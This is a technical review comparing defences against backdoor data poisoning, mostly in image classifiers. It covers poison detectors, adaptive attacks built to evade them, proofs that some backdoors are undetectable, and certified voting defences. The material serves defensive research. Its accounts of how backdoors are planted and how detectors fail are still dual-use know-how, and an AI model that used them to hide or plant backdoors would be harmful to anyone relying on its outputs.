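| SCALE-UP | 100 / 19 | 81 / 30 | 67 / 20 | 91 / 45 |
| TED | 100 / 3 | 88 / 10 | 92 / 11 | 77 / 9 |
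| IBD-PSC | 99 / 5 | 92 / 10 | 93 / 25 | 85 / 12 |
| RPP | 99 / 6 | 92 / 6 | 96 / 20 | 100 / 9 |

SCALE-UP checks whether a prediction stays the same when the pixel values are multiplied, and IBD-PSC multiplies the network's parameters instead. TED tracks how an image's representation changes from layer to layer.

Confusion training caught only 22% of the Narcissus poison, which supports Pan and colleagues' objection to the method. ASSET caught 92% of it with few false alarms, but did much worse on the adaptive patch attack. On balanced data, RPP was not clearly better than TED or IBD-PSC. Its advantage was greatest when class sizes were unequal, though its detection weakened there too. When the target class was 200 times the size of the others, RPP caught 83% of the patch poison and about 42% of the poison in each of the two adaptive attacks.

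Confusion training and ASSET detected no patch poison in the last column. Lin and colleagues suggest that a network trained on classes of such unequal size predicts the large class for most clean images anyway, so confusion training can no longer distinguish them from poison. They suggest that ASSET failed because of batches that contain little or no poison.

RPP also has to start from a network that has learned the backdoor well. At a class imbalance ratio of 200, its elimination rate on the patch attack was 72% after 20 epochs of training and 84% after 100. Lin and colleagues also designed two attacks to break the assumption that poisoned predictions are stable. RPP still caught at least 90% of the poison on balanced data, but at a ratio of 200 it caught 47% in one attack and 60% in the other, and wrongly flagged more than 20% of clean images.

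### Why the published rates disagree

Spectral signatures caught 86% of the poison in the adaptive patch attack here, but only 10% in the latent separability experiments. The next table lists the elimination rates for the two adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 with equal-sized classes.

| Experiments | Network | Poisoned images | Spectral signatures: patch | Spectral signatures: blended | SPECTRE: patch | SPECTRE: blended |
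|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Latent separability | ResNet-20 | 150 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Latent separability | MobileNet-V2 | 150 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Latent separability | VGG-16 | 150 | 53.3% | 59.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Confusion training | ResNet18 | about 150 | 1.1% | 51.6% | 77.8% | 90.2% |
| RPP | PreActResNet18 | not stated | 85.9% | 83.6% | – | – |

How much poison a detector catches depends heavily on the network. With the same attack and the same amount of poison, spectral signatures caught 3% of the patch poison using MobileNet-V2 and 53% using VGG-16. In the confusion training paper, Qi and colleagues report that ResNet18 separates the poison in the blended attack much more clearly than their ResNet-20, which has about one-fortieth as many parameters.

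SPECTRE's improvement from almost nothing to 78% and 90% is also partly due to the number of images it removed. Its false positive rate in the confusion training experiments was 2.0%, so it removed about 1,100 images instead of 225. Removing that many images from the target class at random would have caught about 22% of the poison.

The 86% that Lin and colleagues measured may be due to a larger amount of poison. They required every attack to succeed more than 90% of the time, but with 150 poisoned images the adaptive blended attack reached only 77% on ResNet-20 and 85% on ResNet18, so they may well have used more. Qi and colleagues had found that more poison makes these attacks easier to detect. The network probably does not explain the result, because PreActResNet18 is closely related to ResNet18, with which spectral signatures caught only 1% of the patch poison.

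The false positive rate gives a rough estimate of the number of poisoned images. If spectral signatures removed 1.5 times that number of images from every class, an elimination rate of 85.9% and a false positive rate of 6.7% imply about 240 poisoned images. If the method removed that many images only once, from the whole dataset, the same rates imply about 4,700. Both estimates are well above 150.

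When the target class was only twice the size of the others, spectral signatures caught 11.7% of the adaptive patch poison, down from 85.9%. Lin and colleagues attribute such declines to unequal classes, but part of this one may have occurred because there was less poison to find. Attacks on unequal classes need less poison to succeed, and by the same calculation, the test's false positive rate of 2.8% implies only about 50 or 550 poisoned images, depending on the removal rule.

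## Whether a backdoor trigger can be told from an ordinary feature

Each detector described so far fails against some attack. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, by Khaddaj and colleagues, argues that this is unavoidable, because no method can tell a trigger from an ordinary feature of the images without assuming something about the clean data or the attack.

### Hats and tennis balls

The argument has four premises.

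1. Robust statistics can find bad data only by assuming something about the good data, for example that they follow a Gaussian distribution.
2. Nobody has a comparable description of how photographs are distributed.
3. Poisoned images can look like ordinary ones. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained network more likely to classify it as a cat.
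4. Ordinary images can act like poisoned ones. A network trained on the unaltered ImageNet data can classify a picture of something else as a tennis ball if someone adds a small tennis ball to it. Earlier work found that deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10.

Two datasets could contain the same images of cats in hats, one because owners photographed their cats that way and the other because an attacker added the images. A detector that uses only images and labels must classify both datasets the same way, so it is wrong about one of them.

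This reasoning is sound for triggers that could occur naturally, but many existing triggers could not. Even the pasted hats looked only somewhat realistic, though more careful editing could improve them. An off-colour pixel in the same position in 250 photographs is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But a defender who treats that pixel as a sign of poisoning is assuming that natural features do not look like it, which is consistent with the argument that a defender has to assume something.

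The argument therefore rules out a method that detects every possible backdoor, but it leaves open detecting all backdoors that meet a stated condition, or using other evidence, such as records of who supplied each image. The two examples also differ in practice, because a tennis ball can only produce the label "tennis ball", while an attacker who plants a trigger can choose the label.

### Impossibility theorems

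Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a formal version of the claim. Their detector tests whether a training set contains poison. It has access to the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data, but not to the distribution of the attacker's examples. The poisoned distribution must differ from the clean one by at least 1 − β in total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

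If there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector does no better than guessing in the worst case. If there are |X| possible examples, an error rate of at most α requires a training set of roughly

√(β |X| log(1/2α))

examples or more. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, so |X| is 256^3072. With α = 10% and β = 0.001, the detector would need at least 10^3697 training images. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the requirement is only in the tens.

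A simple case shows why the number is so large. Suppose every possible image is equally likely in the clean data, and the attacker draws only from a secret subset containing a thousandth of them. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.999, but a sample from either looks like a list of unrelated images until it is long enough to contain repeats.

Real photographs are very different from this, and the theorem covers only the worst case. It also counts poison that would not plant a working backdoor, because the definition requires only that poisoned examples differ from clean ones. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific cases. Their lower bound disappears if the clean and poisoned distributions never overlap, which Pan and colleagues assume in their argument for a perfect detector.

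Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable even to someone who has the complete model and its training data. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and covers two simple kinds of model. However, the attacker in the proof is the company that trains the model. The company uses clean data and hides the backdoor in the random numbers that start the training, so there are no poisoned examples to find. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that backdoors planted by poisoning would be undetectable in this sense, because spectral methods can find them.

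### Four kinds of assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume, and identify a weakness in each assumption.

| Assumption | Defences that rely on it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean images have separate representations | Spectral signatures, SPECTRE, activation clustering | Attacks designed to reduce the separation |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | Neural Cleanse | A trigger of another form that still looks natural, such as a hat |
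| Poison does not improve accuracy on clean images | Incompatibility clustering | Some clean-label attacks |
| Features shared by many clean images are enough for good accuracy | Ensembles of models trained on separate parts of the data | Important features that occur in only a few images |

The adaptive attacks tested by Qi and colleagues show how completely the first assumption can fail. Under the fourth assumption, a defence can ignore any feature that occurs in fewer images than an attacker could poison. This guarantees protection against every attack of that size, but the defence also ignores rare features that help the model classify clean images.

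### Incompatibility clustering

*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) makes the third assumption, which is that learning to label a truck with a certain pixel as a "deer" should not help a network recognise real deer, and learning about real deer should not help it assign the false label. The method measures how well a network generalises from one set of images to another, so it does not depend on where the images lie in a representation.

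Let S and T be two sets of training images. The expansion error ε(S | T; α) is the average error on S of a network trained on a random share α of S and T combined. When T is empty, it is written ε(S; α). T is incompatible with S if

ε(S | T; α) ≥ ε(S; α)

so that adding T does not reduce the error on S. Suppose a network trained on half of the clean images gets 20% of them wrong, and adding poison to the pool raises this to 22%. The poison is then incompatible with the clean images. Training on only a share of the images matters because a network trained on all of them could memorise every label, including the false ones.

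Jin and colleagues prove that this property can separate clean data from poisoned data. If every subset of the clean data is incompatible with every subset of the poison, and the reverse, then the smallest subset of the training data that attains the lowest expansion error must be entirely clean or entirely poisoned. This is because removing the incompatible part of a mixed set cannot increase the error on the rest.

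Checking every subset is impossible, so the practical algorithm approximates this.

1. Train a network on a random part of the current set of images.
2. Compute the loss on every image and average it with the losses from earlier rounds.
3. Keep the images with the lowest losses, and return to step 1 with this smaller set. The share kept shrinks over the rounds.
4. When the set reaches its final size, put it aside as one group, and start again with the images that remain.
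5. Train a separate network on each group. Each network votes for every group in which it agrees with more than half of the labels, and its vote counts in proportion to the number of images it was trained on.
6. Keep the groups whose votes represent more than half of the dataset.

Step 6 assumes most of the data is clean. It also requires networks trained on different clean groups to agree, so the method may discard unusual clean images that the other groups do not help classify.

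Jin and colleagues tested their defence on 165 combinations of attack, class and poison share on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and it reduced attack success to below 1% in 134 of them. It did so in 50 of 55 cases at the lowest poison level, usually 5% of one class, and in 36 of 55 at four times that level. Against small patches that make the model mistake one class for another on CIFAR-10, it succeeded in 22 of 24 cases, compared with 5 for the best of three earlier defences. It did worst against triggers that were small pictures, such as a copyright sign, succeeding in 12 of 24 cases on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from about 93% to 91% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at about 94% on GTSRB.

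They also tested the assumption directly and found that adding poison lowered accuracy on clean training images in every poisoned dataset they tried. The clean-label attacks distort images of the target class to resemble other classes before adding the trigger. With these attacks, the poison improved accuracy on the target class, and overall accuracy fell only because the network made more mistakes on the other classes. Without the distortion, a correctly labelled image of a deer with a trigger is still a useful example of a deer, so the poison may well be compatible with the clean data.

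### The trigger as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger affects the model's predictions more strongly than any other feature found in the same number of training images.

- A feature φ is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it contains cat ears or a red square.
- The support of φ is the set of training images that have it.
- The output function g(k) is the average margin on images with the feature when the training set contains exactly k other images with it. The margin is the network's score for the label the image carries minus its highest score for any other label.
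- The strength of the feature is s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k), the gain from adding one more image with the feature.

For example, one more photograph of a rare dog breed may noticeably improve predictions for that breed, while one more photograph containing sky changes very little.

The assumption is closely tied to whether the attack works. With no poisoned images in the training set, the network should not give triggered images the attacker's label, so g(0) is low. If the attack works with p poisoned images, g(p) is high. The strength must therefore be high at some point between 0 and p. Khaddaj and colleagues add that if another feature were stronger than the attacker's trigger, it would make a better trigger, and the defender would have no reason to remove the attacker's first.

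That last point is not fully convincing. A defender has good reason to keep pictures of tennis balls, however strong a feature they are, because the model needs them to recognise tennis balls. The argument also shows only that the strength is high somewhere between 0 and p, while the method measures it at one point. This difference mattered in one of the experiments.

### Measuring strength with datamodels

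In principle, a defender can measure the strength of a known feature by training many networks on random subsets of the data and comparing those that saw different numbers of images with the feature. But the defender does not know which images contain the trigger, so the method has to estimate the strength of every possible feature at once.

Khaddaj and colleagues do this with datamodels. A datamodel for an image z assigns a weight to each training image. The sum of the weights in a training subset predicts the margin on z after training on that subset. To fit the weights, they trained 100,000 networks for each experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. Each network took about 40 seconds to train, and 16 GPUs trained all 100,000 in roughly a day.

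The weights can then be used to estimate the strength of any feature. When an image with the feature replaces one without it in a training subset, the predicted margin on z changes, on average, by the average weight of images with the feature minus the average weight of images without it. The feature's estimated strength is this difference averaged over all images z that have the feature.

With n training images, the error of this estimate is at most C√e·n^(1/4), where C is a constant and e is the datamodels' mean squared error. This bound is too loose to be useful on CIFAR-10. If C is 1 and the datamodels are typically off by 0.1, the bound allows an error of 1.5 in the strength. If each of 750 poisoned images added that much to the margin, they would add more than 1,000 in total, which is far more than is plausible. But in the experiments, the estimates followed the measured strengths closely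 for poisoned images.

### Searching for the poisoned group

Put the weights in a table W with a row for each training image and a column for each image whose margin is being predicted. For a group G of p images, the estimated strength is proportional to

(sum of the weights within G) − (p/n) × (sum of the full columns for G)

The second part is the total expected contribution of a random group of p training images. The defense therefore searches for a group of images that affect one another much more than other images affect them. In this invented example, A and B are poisoned and C and D are clean.

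| Training image | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C | Effect on D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

For A and B, the weights within the group add up to 10 and their full columns also add up to 10, so the score is 10 − ½ × 10 = 5. C and D score 4, and the mixed pair A and C scores 1.5. The search correctly chooses A and B. But if C and D were two photographs of the same rare dog breed and affected each other slightly more, the search would choose them instead.

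Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best group is exactly the poisoned one if the trigger is stronger than every comparable feature by more than the estimation error. Finding that group is NP-hard in general, and a commercial solver took several days on a simplified version of the problem. The defender also doesn't know p. The practical algorithm therefore approximates the search.

1. Choose a group size from ten options between 10 and 5,120.
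2. Start with a random group of that size. Repeatedly swap one member for one non-member, choosing the swap that improves the total most, until no swap helps.
3. Do this 1,000 times for each size.
4. Score each image by how often it appears in the final groups, giving each appearance a weight of 1 divided by the group size.
5. Remove the 10% of images with the highest scores and train a new network.

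*A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph* (2021) had already proposed looking for the group of training points with the highest average influence on one another. It estimated these influences with influence functions, which approximate the effect of removing an example and retraining, instead of training on many subsets.

### Results in eight settings

The experiments covered four attacks with false labels and four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the model in setting 1 correctly classified only 19.9% of images with the trigger. The figure was 20.2% with SPECTRE, 31.0% with spectral signatures, 85.1% with the strongest-feature method and 86.2% with incompatibility clustering. The table shows attack success rates in all eight settings.

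| Setting | Poison | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Incompatibility clustering | Strongest feature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. False labels | 1.5% | 87.9% | 88.3% | 73.8% | 87.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 2. False labels | 5% | 96.4% | 96.3% | 95.4% | – | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3. False labels | 1.5% | 50.5% | 51.3% | 10.4% | 55.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 4. False labels | 5% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.9% | – | 0.8% | 2.3% |
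| 5. Clean-label, distorted | 1.5% | 15.7% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 6. Clean-label, distorted | 5% | 58.6% | 45.4% | 0.7% | 46.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 7. Clean-label, undistorted | 5% | 26.1% | 23.6% | 9.2% | 18.5% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| 8. Clean-label, undistorted | 10% | 50.6% | 44.8% | 24.7% | 44.1% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The paper defines an attacker's budget as a share of the whole training set, so 1.5% would be 750 images. But the poison in setting 8 would then cover all 5,000 images of the target class, so the clean-label percentages may be shares of the class instead.

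Incompatibility clustering did slightly better than the strongest-feature method in the first six settings and kept higher clean accuracy in all eight. The strongest-feature method was clearly better only in settings 7 and 8, where the poisoned images are correctly labelled and undistorted. These are the settings where the incompatibility assumption should be weakest.

The approximate search loses much of the information in the datamodels. In setting 3, the estimated strengths separate poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of 0.98 if the true poisoned group is known, but the scores from the search reach only 0.74. Removing the highest-scoring images still lowered attack success from 50% to about 1%, which suggests that the backdoor needed most of its poisoned images to work.

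All eight datasets contained poison. The method always removes a fixed share of the images, so it would delete thousands from a clean dataset, probably including those with the strongest natural features.

### Why SPECTRE may have failed

SPECTRE had almost no effect in setting 1, although it had nearly eliminated similar attacks in Hayase and colleagues' experiments. Khaddaj and colleagues don't explain why, but the other results offer some clues.

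In setting 6, spectral signatures stopped the attack, but SPECTRE left attack success at 47%. SPECTRE may have chosen the wrong class, as it probably did in Qi and colleagues' tests on traffic signs.

Choosing the wrong class cannot fully explain the poor results in setting 1, because spectral signatures also did badly there and do not have to choose a class. Khaddaj and colleagues used a small network, ResNet-9, which may have separated poisoned images from clean ones less clearly. The number of images each filter removed could also matter, but the paper does not report it.

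### When the strength was zero

The strength assumption initially failed in setting 2. Even with the true poisoned group, the AUROC was only 0.61, compared with at least 0.97 in the other settings. Random halves of the data contained enough poisoned images for the network to learn the backdoor fully. Adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was about zero.

Khaddaj and colleagues solved this by training on random subsets containing 30% of the data instead of 50%, which raised the AUROC to 0.99. They also removed 20% of the images in this setting instead of 10%. But they diagnosed the problem by looking at how the margin changed with the number of poisoned images, which a defender cannot do without knowing which images are poisoned. A defender could try several subset sizes, but each would require training another 100,000 networks, and it isn't clear how to choose between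 the results.

This weakness affects especially effective attacks. The fewer poisoned images a network needs to learn a backdoor, the smaller the subsets must be for the backdoor's strength to be visible.

### Cheaper ways to trace influence

Newer methods can estimate the effect of training data without training thousands of networks. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works backwards through every step of training to calculate how a small change in each training example's weight would affect a particular prediction. Ilyas and Engstrom tested this by removing random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 and retraining. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. This casts some doubt on defences that depend on older approximations of influence.

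Tracing one prediction takes three to five times as long as training the network, or about 15 minutes on one GPU for CIFAR-10. This is far less compute than training 100,000 networks, but the search for a poisoned group requires tracing the predictions for all 50,000 training images. That would take about 520 days on one GPU, compared with about 16 GPU-days for the datamodels.

MAGIC would also probably make the problem in setting 2 worse. It measures the effect of small changes to the full training set, which includes all the poisoned images. If half of the poisoned images are enough for the network to learn the backdoor, slightly reducing the weight of one of them should have almost no effect.

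Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation by tracing combinations of predictions rather than each prediction separately. They used 100 backward passes for 500 test images. Their best method for predicting the effect of removing data then gave predictions that had a correlation of 0.45 with the true changes, compared with 0.91 for 500 separate passes. A second method reconstructs the table of influences, and its error was 16% of the table's overall size with the same 100 passes. It may suit a search for poison better, since the search uses the table directly. Chen and colleagues did not test it on poisoned data or on more than 1,000 predictions at once.

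*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) describes a method that does most of its computation in advance, so that tracing a prediction back to training examples takes about as much computation as making the prediction. Such methods are most useful when someone has already noticed a suspicious prediction. The defender then only needs to find the training examples that caused it, without having to know whether the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset.

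Two experiments suggest that poisoned examples are much easier to find when the search starts from an input that activates the backdoor. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) poisoned 1% of the training images, 50 in each class. Starting from test images with a trigger, its method retrieved the responsible training images almost perfectly, while methods based on influence functions struggled. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) poisoned 5% of the 5,000 examples used to fine-tune a language model. Starting from prompts that activated the backdoor, its method found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Methods based on gradients did badly because the clean and poisoned examples were very similar.

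A defender checking data before deployment usually has no such input. Another possible starting point is a set of trusted examples. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses them to look for abnormal behaviour in a trained model, and tests the approach on seven image backdoors. The trusted examples must be absent from the model's training data, and the traffic-sign experiment used more than 3,000 of them.

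## What the defences cost on clean data

A filter that removes clean images can lower a model's average accuracy. It can also sharply lower accuracy on a small class, or on a rare kind of image within a class, while the average hardly changes. Training extra networks also takes computing time. The defences have these drawbacks even when nobody has poisoned the data.

### Filtering a dataset that contains no poison

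Qi and colleagues ran four filters on the clean CIFAR-10 training set and retrained a network on the remaining images.

| Filter | Clean images discarded | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 92.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 92.0% |
| SCAn | 0% | 92.0% |
| SPECTRE | 1.5% | 91.6% |
| Spectral signatures | 15.0% | 90.9% |

Spectral signatures discarded 7,500 images but lowered accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points, probably because about 4,250 images of each class remained. SPECTRE discarded 750 images and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, a difference that could be due to chance. But SPECTRE takes all its images from one class, so that class lost 15% of its images, the same share that every class lost with spectral signatures. If the whole drop came from that class, its accuracy fell by four points.

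Activation clustering and SCAn discard no images here because they remove images from a class only if they detect a suspicious group in it, and they detect none. When the data is poisoned, they discard some clean images too. Against a trigger that works on only one source class, SCAn discarded 4.9% of the clean images, and accuracy fell from 91.8% to 90.8%. Spectral signatures discarded 4.3% in the same attack, but accuracy fell only to 91.6%. SCAn removes whole groups from the classes it flags, while spectral signatures removes images from all classes, so these results suggest that accuracy falls more when the removals are concentrated in some classes.

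The strongest-feature method of Khaddaj and colleagues removed 10% of the images in setting 1, and clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. Accuracy fell less with spectral signatures, even though that method discarded 15%. The strongest-feature method may reduce accuracy more because it selects images that strongly affect predictions on other images, although the two experiments also used different networks.

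Filtering also takes time, because the defender usually has to train at least twice. In Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman's tests, spectral signatures more than doubled the total time. A developer who keeps collecting data has to spend this extra time again whenever the model needs retraining.

### Rare images and small classes

A filter can mistake a small group of unusual clean images for poison. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 deer photographs in the training set show deer in snow, and a filter removes all of them. If the test set has the same proportions, 20 of its 1,000 deer photographs show snow. If the new model's accuracy on those 20 falls from 90% to 30%, it makes 12 more mistakes, which lowers its accuracy on deer by 1.2 points and its overall accuracy by 0.12 points. A developer would probably attribute such a small change to chance.

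The removed images may be the only ones that could have taught the model what deer look like in snow. Khaddaj and colleagues cite work by Feldman showing that many features a model needs for good accuracy occur in only a few training examples. Tests of filters usually report overall accuracy, and sometimes accuracy on the target class, so they would not reveal a drop in accuracy on rare cases like deer in snow.

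Small classes are at risk because spectral signatures removes the same number of images from every class. On GTSRB, which has 39,209 training images, an assumed poison share of 0.3% means removing about 176 images per class. That is 8% of a class with 2,200 images but 88% of a class with 200. At 0.5%, the rule would remove 294 images per class, or about 32% of all clean images. Qi and colleagues measured 25%, so their implementation probably removed fewer images from the smallest classes. Removing a fixed percentage of each class would avoid this problem, but might leave more poison in a small target class.

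### Voting with separately trained networks

A defender can also limit the influence of poison without trying to find it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this in three steps.

1. Assign each training image to one of k parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on that image. Levine and Feizi add up its pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
2. Train a separate network on each part.
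3. Let each network vote on a new image, and choose the class with the most votes. If there is a tie, the class that comes first in a fixed order wins.

The rule in step 1 assigns each image to a part without using any other image, so adding or removing one image changes only one part. Training must also produce the same network whenever a part contains the same images, so Levine and Feizi sort the images and fix the random numbers that training uses.

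Each added or removed image can therefore change at most one vote. The worst change moves a vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. If n_c is the number of votes for the winning class c, the prediction stays the same after up to

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋

changes. The maximum is over all other classes c′, the term 1[c′ < c] is 1 if c′ comes before c in the tie-breaking order and 0 otherwise, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

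Suppose 50 networks vote on a photograph, giving 29 votes to deer, 10 to horse, 8 to bird and 3 to other classes. Deer comes before horse in the tie-breaking order, so the certificate allows ⌊(29 − 10)/2⌋ = 9 changes. At worst, nine changes would leave deer ahead by 20 votes to 19, and a tenth could reverse the result. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so the certificate covers nine added images but only four altered ones.

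The defender can calculate the limit from networks trained on poisoned data. If the clean dataset is within nine changes of the poisoned one, training on either must give the same prediction. This is a practical advantage over Steinhardt and colleagues' certificate, which requires the clean data.

### Accuracy and the number of parts

The guarantee holds for any clean data, but good accuracy requires common features to be enough to classify new images well, which is the assumption Khaddaj and colleagues identified. If only 20 training images show a useful feature, at most 20 of 50 networks can learn it, and the other 30 can outvote them.

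A prediction guaranteed to survive any nine changes also survives the removal of any nine clean images. So if the model needs a particular group of nine or fewer images to classify a rare case correctly, that prediction cannot be certified against nine changes.

The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The second-to-last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images still have a correct prediction with a certificate. The last column gives the total time to train all the networks on one GPU.

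| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for half the test images | Total training time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 h |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 h |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 h |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 h |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – | 5.0 h |
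| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 h |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 h |

Voting works well on MNIST because a network can learn a lot about handwritten digits from 50 images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with 50 parts is only 70%, compared with more than 90% for typical networks trained on the whole dataset. The certificate for half the test images covers only nine added images, while the backdoor attacks in earlier experiments usually used at least 150. Tolerating 150 changes would require a lead of about 300 votes, and therefore at least 300 networks, but accuracy is already down to 56% with 250.

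More parts make larger leads possible but leave each network with less data. With GTSRB split into 100 parts, each part has only about nine images of each sign on average, and fewer of rare signs. Every prediction also requires running all the networks, so the extra computation continues after training.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that this trade-off is hard to avoid. It proposes that if accurate prediction requires n clean examples, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If this is true, voting among networks trained on separate parts of the data is already close to the best possible defence, provided that the networks learn from as few examples as possible.

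The defence loses much less accuracy on clean data if the attacker can change only labels. In this case, Levine and Feizi let all the networks share features learned from the whole set of images without labels, so each network only has to learn from its own part how to label the images. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, accuracy was 89%, and half the test images had a certificate against 392 changed labels. This version offers no guarantee against attackers who add triggers to the training images.

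Fewer parts, and so fewer networks to train, may be enough against changed labels. The original calculation assumes that one change in a part always flips that part's vote, but a network may need several. If each network needs three wrong labels to change its vote, an attacker must change 27 labels to flip nine votes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates exactly how many wrong labels are needed for infinitely wide networks, which behave like support vector machines. The resulting certificates are significantly stronger for ensembles with few parts.

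### Certificates that also cover the trigger

Levine and Feizi's certificate applies to a fixed test image. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also adds a trigger to that image, which could change many votes. Two methods from 2026 limit the combined effect of the poisoned training data and the trigger. Both use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the data or the training process, repeats this many times, and takes a vote. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's changes, those changes cannot shift the vote far.

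Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train each network on a random sample of the data. Suppose a sample contains k images drawn with replacement from n, of which m are poisoned. The probability that it contains any poison is

q = 1 − (1 − m/n)^k

In the worst case, the poison moves a share q of the votes from the leading class to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if the lead is greater than 2q. With 25 poisoned images among 50,000, the lead must exceed 19 percentage points for samples of 200 images and 79 points for samples of 1,000. Smaller samples therefore give stronger guarantees, but the networks learn less from them.

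Rose and Oprea also add noise to the images, which limits the harm from poison that enters a sample. They calculate this limit with f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. If an attacker moves one image's pixel values by a total distance equal to the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel, the distributions of noisy images with and without the change differ by 38% in total variation distance. One such image in a sample can then change at most 38% of the votes from samples like that one, rather than all of them.

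On the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, this method certified over 45% of test images with 2% poison and a limited trigger. An earlier method that added noise to the whole dataset without sampling was useless beyond 0.5% poison. But 45% is still weak for a two-class task, because a classifier that always answered "1" would be right about half the time, however much of the data was poisoned.

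The guarantee is strongest against small changes. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, most of the benefit of adding noise disappeared when the attacker could move each image by a distance of 2 instead of 1. Noise also lowered accuracy when there was no attack. Random changes to the labels helped only on two-class tasks, because the label is the network's only information about what to learn.

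For backdoors on CIFAR-10, Rose and Oprea trained 1,000 networks, each on 1,000 noisy images. Levine and Feizi's vote used parts of the training data of about that size, without noise, and reached only 70% accuracy with no attack, so Rose and Oprea's vote is probably less accurate. On MNIST, Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 networks.

The other method uses differential privacy, a limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one example. Researchers developed it to protect personal data, but it also limits the influence of a poisoned example. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one example, and any set B of possible models,

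Pr[model from X is in B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[model from X′ is in B] + δ

Here ε is a privacy parameter, not the poison fraction. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends this limit to several changed examples and a changed test image, and finds the smallest δ for every value of ε. With two classes, a prediction is safe if the leading class's share of the votes, p, satisfies

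max over ε of e^(−ε) · (p − δ(ε)) > 1/2

The paper also combines this condition with Levine and Feizi's method by adding noise to the test image. Suppose there are two classes and 50 parts, and the attacker makes five changes to the training data. Without a trigger, the leading class needs more than 60% of the votes. If the attacker can also move the test image by half the standard deviation of the noise, that class needs about 77%.

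Differentially private training limits the length of each example's gradient and adds noise to every update, which usually lowers accuracy. The guarantee also weakens with each extra pass through the data, so the defender cannot recover the lost accuracy just by training for longer. Estimating the votes requires training many models. The experiments started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which helps accuracy, but the certificate does not cover poison in ImageNet.

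### Choosing how many images to remove

A defender who does not know how many images are poisoned has to weigh the loss of clean images against the risk that a backdoor survives. The table shows this tradeoff for a filter that removes 1.5 times the assumed maximum number of poisoned images from each CIFAR-10 class. The last two columns assume that the filter ranks every poisoned image as more suspicious than every clean one, so real results could be worse.

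| Assumed maximum | Images removed per class | Clean images lost if there is no poison | Poison left if there are 250 | Poison left if there are 500 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 150 | 3% | 100 | 350 |
| 250 | 375 | 7.5% | 0 | 125 |
| 500 | 750 | 15% | 0 | 0 |

On CIFAR-10, overestimating the number of poisoned images is usually safer than underestimating it. Discarding 15% of the clean images lowered average accuracy by about one point. In Qi and colleagues' tests, a backdoor attack that blended a faint picture into the images succeeded 81% of the time with 100 poisoned images and 70% with 50, so a defender cannot assume that a few dozen are harmless. Where data come from known sources, the number of images from untrusted contributors gives an upper limit on the number poisoned, although it may be too high to be useful.

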